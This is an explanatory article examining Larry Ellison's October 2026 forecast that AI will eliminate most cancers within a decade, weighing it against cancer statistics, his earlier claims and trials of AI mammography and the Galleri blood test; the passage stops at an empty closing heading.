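# Larry Ellison's October 2026 forecast that AI will eliminate most cancers within a decade

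## What Ellison predicted, and what it would mean for most cancers to disappear

On 27 October 2026, Larry Ellison predicted that artificial intelligence would make most cancers disappear within five years, and certainly within ten. He was speaking in Las Vegas at Oracle AI World, the annual conference of Oracle, the American software company he co-founded in 1977. The National's *Oracle's Larry Ellison hails Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman as smartest engineers* (2025) lists him as executive chairman and chief technology officer. Oracle sells databases, business software and cloud computing, and since buying the medical-records company Cerner in 2022 it has also been a large supplier of hospital software.

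That puts the deadline at October 2031, or October 2036 at the latest. Whether either date is plausible depends a good deal on what "disappear" means, because some possible meanings are far harder to achieve than others.

### The keynote

Oracle (2026) listed the session as "The new Oracle Health application suite and the age of AI", and much of the talk was a pitch for Oracle Health, the company's medical software business. *Larry Ellison's AI pitch to Epic hospitals* (Bruce, 2026) reported that Ellison was courting hospitals that already run the electronic health record (EHR) software made by Epic, Oracle's main competitor. Hospitals use EHR software to keep and use patients' records.

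Ellison also discussed cancer when he talked about Oracle's products. In *Larry Ellison Says Oracle Health Modules Plug Into Epic*, Smith (2026) recounts Ellison's example of an Epic hospital that wants Oracle's oncology module. The module would find the cancer staff, the patient's record and the latest laboratory results through the hospital's existing connections. Oracle has also built an Nvidia model into its platform to look for cancerous lesions in lung CT scans. Ellison therefore made his forecast during a sales talk, and the company he founded stands to gain if hospitals believe it.

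After Ellison's opening remarks, Seema Verma joined him on stage and asked why health care mattered so much to him. Verma is Executive Vice President and General Manager of Oracle Health and Life Sciences, according to Oracle, and once ran the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the US agency in charge of public health insurance for older and poorer Americans. The fullest accounts of Ellison's answer are in Hebrew, by Ayala Or-El, who covered the conference for the Israeli news site ynet. In *רוב סוגי הסרטן ייעלמו בתוך 10 שנים*, Or-El (2026) reports that he said everything is personal. His mother died of cancer during his first year at the University of Illinois. His family had decided he would be a doctor, and he had read a lot about medicine. He knew she was ill and in hospital, but he was in denial and did not understand how bad things were. He called her death an enormous shock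 and one of the hardest experiences of his life.

Ellison made the forecast in the same conversation, calling the disappearance of most types of cancer the greatest gift that AI would give the world. He insisted that the treatments would not be only for the rich of New York and California. He pointed to drug discovery and development, diagnosis and wider access to treatment as areas that AI could already change. Or-El cautioned her readers that this was Ellison's own far-reaching forecast and that no medical consensus supports it.

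*החזון של אורקל* (Or-El, 2026), her longer article a few days later, gives the rest of his list. Ellison said surgical robots would see a tumour at the level of its cells and might cut out only the cancerous ones, with very little harm to healthy tissue. The robots would improve from good to nearly perfect and cost less. A year earlier, The National reported, he had said that robots would be much better surgeons than people. He also complained that clinical trials take place mainly at big research hospitals in major cities and so draw on too narrow a mix of people. Oracle's software, linked to hospitals that use rival systems, would let patients join a trial from anywhere, he said, and he mentioned a trial network in Africa in which Oracle takes part.

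He then proposed that governments tax the economic value robots produce and use the money to pay everyone a "universal high income", as part of a future in which AI makes the world "healthier and wealthier" (Hale, 2026, *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich*).

### The wording

The best English version of the forecast is the summary line of *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier* (Nagraj, 2026), which The National published within hours of the speech. According to that line, AI will give clinical trials a lift, and most cancers will be gone in "five to 10 years". Only the time span is in quotation marks, so "gone" may be Ellison's word or an editor's. Or-El gives the whole sentence, but in Hebrew translation, so her articles are better evidence of what he meant than of which English verb he used. Hatoni's article *לארי אליסון* (2026),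 also in Hebrew, has a stronger verb in its headline, closer to "wipe out". The least precise version is in an unsigned online poll, *Which of Larry Ellison's healthcare predictions will become routine within five years?*, which shortens the forecast to "Cancer will disappear" and omits "most".

These versions agree on the gist but differ in two ways that will affect how the forecast is scored. One is timing. In Or-El's version, Ellison expects it to take five years and ten at most. A range of "five to 10 years" commits him to nothing by 2031. It seems fairest to hold him to 2036 and treat 2031 as his hope.

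The other is what "most" applies to. Nagraj gives the phrase as *most cancers*, which an English reader could take to mean most cases or most types. Or-El and Hatoni both give it as *most types of cancer*. The two readings could differ by millions of deaths a year because some types kill far more people than others.

### Many diseases, and how to count them

Cancer is a family of more than a hundred diseases in which some of the body's own cells acquire genetic changes, multiply without the usual limits and invade the tissue around them. These diseases start in different organs and kinds of cell, different mutations drive them, and a drug that eliminates one tumour may do nothing to another in the same organ. Survival also varies widely. In the United States, setting aside deaths from other causes, about 98% of people with thyroid cancer are alive five years after diagnosis, compared with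 about 13% of people with pancreatic cancer.

The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer estimated that there were 20 million new cancer cases and 9.7 million cancer deaths worldwide in 2022. Lung, colorectal, liver, breast and stomach cancer accounted for about half of the deaths. Eliminating every other type would more than satisfy "most types", but nearly five million people a year would still die of cancer.

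The Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running project that estimates the causes of death in every country, gives a slightly newer estimate of 18.5 million new cases and 10.4 million deaths in 2023. It leaves out the common skin cancers that rarely kill, which explains much of why its case count is lower. For the United States, the American Cancer Society projected about 2.11 million new cases and 626,000 deaths in 2026.

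The two basic measures of cancer in a population are *incidence*, the number of new cases in a given period, and *mortality*, the number of deaths from cancer in that period. Statisticians usually convert both to rates per 100,000 people and adjust them for age, because cancer is mostly a disease of later life. An ageing country will see more cancer every year even if the risk at any given age stays the same.

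The age-adjusted US cancer death rate fell 34% between 1991 and 2022, from about 215 per 100,000 to about 142, even though the number of Americans who died of cancer each year rose from about 515,000 to about 608,000. The rate is the better guide to whether medicine is making progress against cancer.

*Five-year survival* is the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, usually adjusted for deaths from other causes. For all cancers together, it has reached 70% among Americans diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, up from about half in the mid-1970s, according to the American Cancer Society. Much of that gain is real, but survival can mislead when used to judge a forecast that relies on earlier detection, because it is measured from diagnosis. Suppose a woman's cancer will kill her at 70. If her doctors find it when she is 67, she counts as a death within five years, but if a scan finds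 it when she is 64, she counts as a survivor even though she still dies at 70. Mortality avoids this problem because it counts her death at 70 in either case.

*Metastasis*, the spread of a cancer from where it began to other parts of the body, causes most cancer deaths. A surgeon can often remove a single tumour, but once its cells have settled in the liver, the bones and the brain, there is usually too much to cut out, and treatment has to reach the whole body. Among Americans whose cancer had already spread to distant organs at diagnosis, five-year survival has also risen, from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 35% now, though roughly two in three still die of the disease within five years.

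A *cure* means that the cancer is gone and will never come back. Researchers can't observe that it will never return, so they instead look for the point after which a group of patients dies no faster than other people of the same age. For many tumours that point comes around five years after treatment. For others it comes much later, if at all, and the common hormone-sensitive kind of breast cancer can return fifteen or twenty years after treatment. Some patients are not cured but do not die of their cancer either. Most people with chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer that used to kill within several years, now take a daily pill and live about as long as other people of their age.

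### Three readings of "disappear"

The plainest reading of "eliminate" is that there will be *few new cases*, which is what the word means for smallpox. The World Health Organization has a similar goal for cervical cancer, which it would consider eliminated at fewer than four new cases a year per 100,000 women. That goal is realistic because a virus causes nearly all cervical cancer and there is a vaccine against the virus. Most other cancers have no such single cause to remove. The US incidence rate for all cancers together is around 445 new cases a year per 100,000 people.

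Time is against this reading as well. Many solid tumours take ten years or more to develop from the first mutated cells to something a doctor can find, so a good part of the cancers of 2031, and some of those of 2036, are already growing in people who feel perfectly well. Almost nothing on Ellison's list would stop them from forming. Earlier detection tends to push incidence up at first, since it turns up tumours that would otherwise have come to light later or never. (Colonoscopy is an exception, because the doctor can remove growths before they turn into cancer.)

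*Few deaths* would mean that people still get cancer, as they still get bacterial pneumonia, but seldom die of it. Prevention, cures, and drugs that hold a tumour in check for thirty years, as with chronic myeloid leukaemia, would all count. This reading is also the easiest to check, since countries with good death registration publish the numbers every year.

The link between the two is simple in outline:

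deaths ≈ new cases × the share of patients whom the cancer eventually kills

In the American projections for 2026, that share is 626,000 deaths divided by 2.11 million new cases, or about 30%. For the world in 2022, it is 9.7 million divided by 20 million, or about 49%. These figures are rough because many of the people who die in a given year were diagnosed in an earlier one, when there were fewer cases. If incidence stays the same, halving deaths would lower the share to about 15% in the United States and about 24% worldwide, so the worldwide share would have to fall below the current American one.

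The remaining reading is *most patients curable*. If "most" means only "more than half", this is hardly a forecast, because it is already true or close to it. Seven in ten American patients live at least five years after diagnosis, and by the rough division above, about half of the world's patients do not die of their cancer, though not all of them are cured in the strict sense. Ellison was plainly predicting something that had not yet happened.

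The claim is empty unless it covers most of the people cancer now kills. That means people whose disease has spread, people with cancers such as pancreatic cancer, and the many patients in poorer countries who never get existing treatments. If most of them could be cured, deaths would fall by more than half, so this reading then differs from the previous one mainly in timing. A treatment that reached the market in 2036 might make a cancer curable that year but take several more years to lower the death rate. Of the three readings, curability therefore allows the most time.

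The best-supported interpretation of Ellison's forecast is that AI will make most of the cancers that now kill people curable, in most places, by 2036. The verb alone suggests few new cases, but nearly everything around it suggests cure. New drugs, better diagnosis, more precise surgery and wider access all help people who already have cancer, and the death he gave as his reason for caring was a patient's. In October 2024 his phrase was "curing cancer", as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Curing cancer, streamlining EHRs top Oracle Health's goals*. This interpretation is generous, because the slow growth of tumours alone would make the forecast unlikely to come true if the verb were taken literally.

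One can also check this reading against mortality, with some allowance for the lag. A fall of about half in the age-adjusted death rate is the least that could count as "most".

### How fast deaths would have to fall

If a death rate falls by the same fraction *r* every year, the fraction remaining after *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The US cancer death rate has recently fallen by roughly 1.5% a year. At that pace, it would fall by about 7% in five years and about 14% in ten, since 0.985¹⁰ is about 0.86.

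Solving the formula for *r* gives the annual decline needed to reach a given target. Halving in *n* years requires *r* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*), which is 6.7% a year over ten years and 12.9% a year over five. The same calculation for other targets gives the following results.

| Total fall in the death rate | Annual fall needed over ten years | Annual fall needed over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (the recent US trend, kept up for ten years) | 1.5% | 3.0% |
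| 50% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 75% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| 90% | 20.6% | 36.9% |

At its recent decline of 1.5% a year, the American rate would take about 46 years to halve, until the early 2070s. To halve by 2036, it would have to start falling about four and a half times as fast immediately. Halving by 2031 would require it to fall more than eight times as fast. If the decline stayed at 1.5% a year until 2031 while new treatments went through testing, the rate would then have to fall by nearly 12% a year to reach half its current level by 2036.

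A fall of 1.5% a year is already better than the average from 1991 to 2022, which was about 1.3%. The American Cancer Society credits the long decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. New medicine played no part in the share that comes from smokers having quit decades ago. The largest fall the society had recorded in a single year was 2.4%, between 2017 and 2018.

Progress has been even slower worldwide. The Global Burden of Disease study found that the age-adjusted cancer death rate fell by 24% between 1990 and 2023, or about 0.8% a year. Ellison said that the benefit would not stop at New York and California, so his forecast should arguably be judged by the worldwide rate. To halve in ten years, that rate would have to fall about eight times as fast as it has since 1990.

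All this concerns rates, but someone who heard the forecast on the news would probably think of the number of deaths, which is harder to bring down. Between 1991 and 2022, US cancer deaths rose by about 18% although the death rate fell by 34%, which implies that population growth and ageing pushed the number up by nearly 2% a year. If that continues, the rate would have to fall by about 8.4% a year to halve the number of US cancer deaths in ten years.

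Declines of this size have happened for single cancers. Melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, is the best recent case. Two new kinds of drug came into use from 2011, one that releases a brake on the immune system and one that blocks a mutation found in about half of melanomas. Between 2013 and 2017, the American death rate from melanoma fell by roughly 7% a year among people aged 20 to 64, slightly faster than the pace needed to halve it in ten years. The decline lasted about four years in those figures, and melanoma causes between one and two percent of American cancer deaths. For decades before the new drugs, almost nothing had worked against melanoma once it had spread. Ellison's forecast would require a similar decline in lung, bowel, breast, liver, stomach and pancreatic cancer at roughly the same time, sustained for ten years.

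## Ellison's earlier claims about AI and cancer

Ellison had been making public claims about AI and cancer for at least four years before the October 2026 keynote. At first he talked about keeping cancer patients out of hospital. By 2024 he was discussing a cure. He talked about a vaccine in early 2025 and robot surgeons later that year. He does not appear to have given a timeframe for any of these until he said "five to ten years".

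### From fewer hospital stays to a possible cure

On 18 October 2022, a few months after Oracle bought Cerner, Ellison gave the keynote at CloudWorld, the conference that Oracle later renamed AI World. His theme was the difficulty of building health records around the patient instead of the hospital (Preston, 2022, *Larry Ellison commits Oracle to take on healthcare's biggest challenges*). His cancer example in this period was an AI module for monitoring patients through their treatment, which Ronin, an Oracle partner, had worked on with MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. Oracle presented such modules as a way for leading centres to share their expertise with other hospitals.

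On an earnings call on 9 March 2023, Ellison said the system could cut hospital admissions and readmissions by 30%, according to Becker's Hospital Review. ChatGPT had been out for about three months, and he argued that fewer readmissions at MD Anderson mattered more than a chatbot that could write his high-school essay. The claim was modest and fairly easy to check, since hospitals count their readmissions. It concerned managing cancer rather than curing it.

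At the Oracle Health Summit in Nashville on 29 and 30 October 2024, Ellison and Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, said in separate sessions that recent technology had made them excited about the prospect of curing cancer. Ellison acknowledged that the idea "sounds crazy" because people had been trying for a while, but he said it was a good time to pursue a cure "with a reasonable chance of being successful", according to Becker's Hospital Review, which cited the Nashville Business Journal.

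A "reasonable chance" could mean 20% or 60%, and Ellison did not say what would count as success or how long it might take. He was judging whether the attempt was worthwhile, not predicting that it would work.

*Health data should be as global, accessible as credit cards* (Ricadela, 2024), Oracle's own account of the talk, omits the remark about a cure. Ellison was on stage with Sir John Bell, who ran the Oxford site of the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation that Ellison founded. In this account, Ellison talked mostly about data. A merchant abroad can check an American's credit in seconds, he said, but a foreign hospital cannot look up an injured traveller's blood type or allergies. He wanted records software that would help doctors find patients with similar genetic responses to a drug and search journals for suitable treatments. A clinic in a remote western state would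 then have the same information as a big-city cancer centre. He expected better results from genetically targeted treatments, machines that read longer stretches of DNA, and AI that matches patients to the drugs most likely to help them. He also predicted longer lives and lower costs, again without giving a date.

### The 48-hour vaccine

Ellison's best-known claim about cancer came at the White House on 21 January 2025. President Trump was announcing Stargate, a new company that planned to invest $500 billion in American data centres for AI, with Oracle, OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank among its backers. Ellison speaks about health twice in the transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (Trump, 2025).

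In his opening remarks, Ellison returned to medical records. He said a doctor on a remote reservation would be able to see how a specialist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York cancer hospital, would treat the same patient. Trump then asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how AI would help against cancer and other diseases. Altman said it would lead to cures "at an unprecedented rate" and suggested the others could say more. Ellison asked to step in.

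Ellison said that because fragments of a tumour float in the blood, AI can read a blood test to find cancers early and pick out the ones that seriously threaten the patient. He said the next steps would be to sequence the tumour's genes and design a vaccine for that one person, which robots would make in about 48 hours, again with the help of AI.

This is a *personalised cancer vaccine*. Unlike a measles vaccine, it treats a disease the patient already has. It trains the immune system to attack that patient's *neoantigens*, the altered protein fragments that a tumour's mutations produce. Ellison specified an mRNA vaccine, which gives the body instructions for making those fragments. Two of the main COVID-19 vaccines used the same method.

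Ellison first describes 48 hours as the time needed to make the vaccine once the tumour has been found and sequenced. Moments later he asks his audience to imagine having the vaccine "available in 48 hours", which sounds more like the time a patient would wait. That wait would also have to include sequencing the tumour, designing the vaccine and checking the finished dose. Neither timeline allows for the trials needed to show that the vaccine works, and no regulator had approved such a vaccine.

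Ellison called the vaccine something "we're working on" but did not say who was developing it or how far the work had progressed. He ended by calling all this "the promise of AI and the promise of the future". His remarks could easily be misread as saying that a cancer vaccine was two days away.

Three weeks later, on 12 February, Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, interviewed Ellison at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. Ellison appeared by video link (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2025, *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to 'unify all the national data'*). He again discussed early diagnosis and the vaccine, saying AI would be able to design vaccines "custom-made for your genomics and your specific tumor antigens" (Evans 2025, *Oracle's Larry Ellison on AI*). This time he credited the next generation of AI, which he said would reason much faster than people and find things they would miss.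 He expected artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, "in the not-too-distant future", and gave no more specific timetable in his remarks on medicine that day.

He also attached a condition. The Sociable's *Oracle's Larry Ellison calls for a 'single, unified data platform'* (2025) quotes him as saying that patients would get earlier diagnosis, better treatment and cheaper care as long as countries put all their health data in one place. He talked about moving data from 3,000 separate sources into a single database. Oracle sells databases, so governments could meet this condition by buying more from the company. The organisers' press release, World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025), covers the argument about data at length but does not mention cancer.

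In Dubai, Ellison set a firm deadline for ending passwords but none for cancer. Kumar (2025), in *WGS 2025*, quotes him as saying that year would be the last in which anyone logged into an Oracle system with a password. Eight months later, he still listed the end of passwords among the things Oracle was working on.

### Diagnosis and robot surgeons

He gave that list in a keynote of nearly two hours at Oracle AI World in Las Vegas on 14 October 2025, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle CTO Larry Ellison on AI use cases*. Much of the keynote concerned data centres and databases, but it included his most detailed remarks on cancer before the 2026 forecast. Investing.com's machine-made transcript, *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025), is rough in places but understandable.

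Ellison's first example of a use for AI models was early cancer diagnosis. He said one of Oracle's partners could already identify a cancer from an image of a biopsy slide in a few minutes, sparing patients a week or two of worry while they waited for genetic tests. He also belonged to a project called "the dog's nose", which was building sensors to smell cancer, as dogs can.

He spent longer on a machine that would sequence all the genetic material in a blood sample. It would identify infections, including new ones, and *circulating tumour DNA*, the fragments that tumours shed into the blood. He was more careful about this idea than he had been at the White House. He said the immune system clears many cancers before they cause symptoms, so a test that reported every fragment would frighten people about disease that needed no treatment. He called such false positives "deadly". AI would have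 to tell harmless fragments from dangerous ones, and if it could, the test had "the promise" of very early diagnosis.

Ellison was less cautious about surgery. His example was Mohs surgery, in which a surgeon removes a skin cancer one thin layer at a time and checks each layer under a microscope, to spare as much healthy skin as possible. Ellison said a robot would not have to stop to check, because it could see individual cells as it worked and cut between the healthy ones and the cancer. Surgeons normally remove a rim of tissue around a tumour, the *surgical margin*, and examine it for cancer cells left behind. A robot that could see where the cancer ended would need to remove almost no margin. "The surgery will be perfect," he said. He described the robot's ability to see cells in the present tense and called the cutting "truly stunning to watch", but he named no robot, hospital or patient.

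Ellison spent much less time on drug treatment, saying only that AI models could design drugs that people cannot. The transcript does not mention the personalised vaccine, which was the high point of his White House remarks nine months earlier. The only cancer cures he mentioned were those the immune system achieves by itself.

Ellison said Oracle's software would alert a doctor when a new clinical trial suited a patient's type of cancer. He also complained that some regulators, whom he declined to name, wanted trial results printed and sent to them in boxes. He said this made new drugs "incredibly expensive" and very slow to arrive. Trials had a much larger role in his 2026 forecast.

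Oracle returned to the subject of cancer at its Health and Life Sciences Summit in Orlando in September 2026, a month before Ellison's forecast. On 23 September Oracle (2026) announced an EHR for oncology, presumably the basis of the cancer module that Ellison would soon offer to Epic's hospitals. For the next day of the summit, Oracle advertised a panel called "The Future of Fighting Cancer" with Tomislav Mihaljevic, the chief executive of the Cleveland Clinic, and a separate session on Ellison's vision for "a more intelligent healthcare system". Its descriptions of the two sessions said that AI was "revolutionizing oncology" but did not mention a cure or a date.

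### How a chance became a deadline

| Occasion | What Ellison stressed | Strongest claim about cancer | Date for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keynote and earnings call, 2022–23 | Software that monitors patients during treatment | 30% fewer hospital admissions and readmissions | None |
| Oracle Health Summit, October 2024 | Shared records, genetically targeted treatment | A "reasonable chance" of success in pursuing a cure | None |
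| White House, January 2025 | Blood tests, personalised vaccines | A vaccine made in about 48 hours | None |
| Dubai, February 2025 | Pooled national data, more powerful AI | Early diagnosis and custom-made vaccines | None |
| Oracle AI World, October 2025 | Diagnosis, robot surgeons | "Perfect" surgery | None |
| Oracle AI World, October 2026 | Drug discovery, diagnosis, surgery, trials, access | Most types of cancer gone | Five years, ten at most |

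The technology Ellison put forward kept changing. He talked about a vaccine, then dropped it and later turned to robots. Because he did not report each year on the progress of the same vaccine, his growing confidence cannot be traced to trial results. He stayed longer with early diagnosis and with the argument that AI needs access to medical records, which is the idea closest to Oracle's business. His 2026 forecast combined most of his earlier ideas and added a date.

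In October 2024, Ellison thought a cure was worth attempting. Three days short of two years later, in October 2026, he said it would take ten years at most. He does not seem to have explained the change publicly. He cites no clinical trial results in either the White House transcript or the October 2025 one, though one would expect a date for a cancer treatment to be based on them.

His remarks in Dubai suggest one explanation for the deadline. Someone who expects superintelligence soon, and thinks it will discover what human researchers cannot, could naturally conclude that most cancers will be gone within about a decade. The deadline would then be mostly a forecast about AI, and it would make sense for it to become more definite as AI improved, regardless of progress in cancer medicine. This is a guess about his reasoning, but it fits the record better than the idea that he named a date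 because he had something to sell, since he had been selling hospital software at most of these events without naming one.

### What is possible and what patients receive

In these talks, Ellison mostly makes claims about what is technically possible. He says that a blood test can find a cancer, that a vaccine can be made in 48 hours, and that a robot can see a single cell. These claims could be true even if no patient ever benefited. He presented only a few things as already working, chiefly the software at MD Anderson and the partner that reads biopsy slides, and neither of those cures cancer.

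Ellison's 2026 forecast can come true only if patients actually receive whatever eliminates cancer. Someone could therefore accept all his claims from the previous two years about what can be done and still doubt the forecast.

Ellison has acknowledged that cost can keep medical advances from reaching patients. In the October 2025 keynote, he argued that there was no point in prescribing the diabetes drug Ozempic to a British patient who could not afford it if the National Health Service would not pay. The service does pay for Ozempic for many people with type 2 diabetes, but his general point is sound. He also said that his blood-sequencing machine could not cost a million dollars, or even $100,000, if hospitals all over the world were to have one, and he proposed building it in robot factories.

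The obstacles he described were mostly price, paperwork and scattered data, all of which software or automation might reduce. He said much less about the time it takes to give patients a new treatment and see whether they live longer, and faster paperwork does not shorten that time.

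## Finding cancers earlier

Earlier detection is the part of Ellison's forecast with the most direct evidence, because very large trials are already using AI to read scans and blood tests. Doctors classify most solid tumours from stage 1, when the tumour is small and has not spread, to stage 4, when it has spread to distant organs. About nine in ten people with bowel cancer live at least five years if doctors find it at stage 1, compared with about one in ten at stage 4, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New NHS blood test trial to help spot cancers earlier* (2026).

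Many more cancers could be found early. Screening, which means testing people who have no symptoms, finds only about 14% of cancers in the United States and 6% in the United Kingdom, according to *Evaluating the Safety, Performance and Clinical Utility of a Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). About 70% of American cancer deaths come from types with no recommended screening.

But finding a tumour early helps only if treatment works better at that point, and the advantage varies a lot between cancers. *NHS-Galleri* (Swanton, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) gives five-year survival in England for bowel cancer as 64% at stage 3 and 11% at stage 4. For lung cancer the figures are 17% and 4.5%, and for pancreatic cancer 9% and 2%. Finding a pancreatic cancer at stage 3 instead of stage 4 therefore helps the patient very little with today's treatments.

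Early detection doesn't usually lower incidence either. Screening raises incidence at first, but the rise should fade in time. If it doesn't, screening is probably also finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

### How survival can rise while deaths stay the same

*Lead-time bias* is the apparent gain in survival that comes from counting survival from an earlier diagnosis. If a woman will die at 70 no matter when her doctors find her cancer, finding it earlier lengthens her survival after diagnosis but not her life. *Overdiagnosis* is the detection of a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, because it grows too slowly or because the person dies of something else first.

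Suppose doctors diagnose 100 people a year with a certain cancer after symptoms appear. Of these, 60 die of it within five years and the other 40 are cured. A new test then finds the same tumours three years sooner, but earlier treatment works no better. The same 60 people die on the same dates. Because 30 of them now live more than five years after diagnosis, the five-year survival rate rises from 40% to 70%. If the test also finds 50 harmless tumours, the rate rises further.

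| | People diagnosed | Alive after five years | Five-year survival | Eventual deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 100 | 40 | 40% | 60 |
| Same tumours, found three years sooner | 100 | 70 | 70% | 60 |
| The same, plus 50 harmless tumours | 150 | 120 | 80% | 60 |

The survival rate has doubled, even though nobody has lived any longer. The 50 extra patients are worse off, since most of them will have had surgery or drugs they did not need. Something like this happened in South Korea, where diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose about fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011 as cheap ultrasound scans became popular. Deaths from the disease hardly changed.

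Doctors cannot tell which patients were overdiagnosed. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning people to screening or no screening and then counting the deaths in each group.

### How software reads a scan

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts, usually with two views of each. To build a program that reads mammograms, developers start with a very large collection of old ones for which biopsies or later follow-up showed whether the woman had cancer. They train a neural network on these images, which means adjusting its internal numbers slightly after each error until its answers match the known outcomes.

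The trained network takes a new mammogram as a grid of brightness values. Its first layers pick out simple features such as edges and bright specks. Later layers combine these into patterns that can be signs of cancer, such as a cluster of calcium specks or a lump with spiky borders. The program gives each suspicious spot a score, then combines the scores into one for the whole examination. A radiologist still decides whether to call the woman back.

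A lung CT scan is a stack of hundreds of thin cross-sections, so the software searches in three dimensions for nodules, which are small rounded spots. Most are harmless. A nodule can look like a blood vessel in a single slice, but only a vessel continues through the neighbouring slices. The software then measures each nodule, estimates the chance that it is cancer and, if there is an older scan, checks whether the nodule has grown.

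Smith reports Ellison's remark about the Nvidia lung-scan model in Oracle's platform but gives no figures for the model's accuracy. Good evidence supports lung scanning. In 2011 the American National Lung Screening Trial found that low-dose CT scans cut lung cancer deaths among heavy smokers by about 20% compared with chest X-rays. Radiologists read those scans without modern AI, so the trial did not measure what software adds.

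### The Swedish mammography trial

A large trial has addressed that question for breast cancer. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on nearly 106,000 Swedish women screened between April 2021 and December 2022. A randomly chosen half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, software scored each mammogram first. One or two radiologists then read it, depending on the score, and the software marked suspicious spots for them, as Lund University explains.

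Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. The rest were found later, between screening rounds. False alarms were equally common in both groups, at about 1.5% of women without cancer. Interim results had already shown that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

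The trial's main *endpoint*, the outcome it was designed to measure, was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. Interval cancers are a better guide than detection alone, because finding more cancers at screening could mean more overdiagnosis. If screening catches dangerous tumours sooner, fewer should appear between rounds. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. That is 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant and could be due to chance.

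Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and the trial met that standard. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the larger ones (38 against 48), though these comparisons were only descriptive. Detection improved for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the duct or lobule where they began. This is mildly reassuring, because doctors worry most about overdiagnosis of confined cancers.

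The trial did not measure deaths. Sweden already had a good screening programme, so AI's clearest contribution there may be saving radiologists time. In a country with too few radiologists, this could make screening possible for women who now get none.

### Looking for tumour DNA in blood

A multi-cancer blood test checks for many cancers at once, while scans look at one organ at a time. Ellison meant this kind of test when he spoke of blood tests at the White House. The one with the most evidence is Galleri, made by the American company GRAIL.

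Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the bloodstream, and so do tumour cells. The laboratory separates out the plasma, the liquid part of the blood, which contains these fragments. Galleri examines them mainly for *methylation*, small chemical tags on DNA that help control which genes are active, rather than for mutations. The pattern of tags differs between cell types, such as liver and lung, and between healthy and cancerous cells.

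A chemical treatment changes the untagged letters of the DNA but not the tagged ones, so a sequencer can tell them apart. Probes pull out the most informative stretches of DNA, the sequencer reads them, and a machine-learning program compares the result with patterns it learned from people with and without cancer. The program reports whether there is a cancer signal and, if so, one or two places where the cancer probably started. The patient then needs scans and usually a biopsy to find out whether there is a tumour.

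Nearly all the DNA fragments in a blood sample come from healthy cells. A small tumour sheds so little DNA that a tube of blood may contain none of it, and better software can't detect DNA that isn't in the sample. Early cancers, the ones most worth finding, are therefore the hardest to detect in blood.

### The trial in England's health service

The NHS-Galleri trial recruited about 142,000 volunteers aged 50 to 77 in eight regions of England and split them at random into two equal groups. Both groups kept their usual NHS screening, and one also had the Galleri test once a year for three years. *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (Gibbs, 2026) summarises the two papers on the results, which appeared in September 2026 in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *Nature Medicine*.

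The trial missed its main endpoint. The researchers had hoped for 20% fewer diagnoses at stages 3 and 4 across twelve cancers, including lung, bowel, pancreatic and ovarian cancer. They found 706 such diagnoses in the tested group and 688 in the control group. Allowing for chance, these counts are consistent with anything from 8% fewer late-stage diagnoses to 14% more.

The yearly results from Swanton and colleagues are more encouraging. Each cell gives the tested group first and the control group second. The yearly figures do not add up to the total because some cancers could not be assigned to a year.

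| | Stages 3 and 4 together | Stage 4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 250 v 211 | 117 v 128 |
| Second round | 179 v 189 | 78 v 100 |
| Third round | 214 v 243 | 104 v 142 |
| Whole trial | 706 v 688 | 342 v 397 |

Stage 4 diagnoses fell by 14%, and diagnoses at stages 1 and 2 rose by 16%. But stage 3 diagnoses also rose, which spoiled the main result. Subtraction gives 364 stage 3 cases in the tested group and 291 in the control group. Some of the extra patients would probably have reached stage 4 without the test, which would be a real gain. Others may have had cancers that doctors would have found a year or two later, still at stage 3. In that case, the matching cancers in the control group had not yet been diagnosed when counting stopped. The NHS-Galleri team plans to repeat the analysis with another twelve months of data, which should help separate the two explanations.

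The fall in stage 4 cases is uncertain. The uncertainty range runs from 26% fewer cases to 0.2% fewer, so it only just excludes no effect. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III...*, calls the fall not significant. That doesn't fit the range, although researchers normally treat secondary results as tentative when the main endpoint has failed. Across all cancer types, not only the chosen twelve, the fall was 11% and could have been due to chance.

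Of the people who tested positive, 52% turned out to have cancer, and only 0.45% of those without cancer got a false alarm, which is impressive for a test of apparently healthy people. But the test detected only 31% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of it, finding 937 and missing 2,114. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test in the randomized controlled NHS-Galleri trial* also shows that the share of positive results that proved to be cancer fell from 58% in the first round to 46% in the third, as one would expect once the first test had found the cancers that were easiest to detect.

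The tested group also had more recorded cancers, 3,637 versus 3,400, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. Nobody yet knows how many of the 237 extra cases are cancers found earlier and how many are overdiagnosis.

### How the makers and the critics read it

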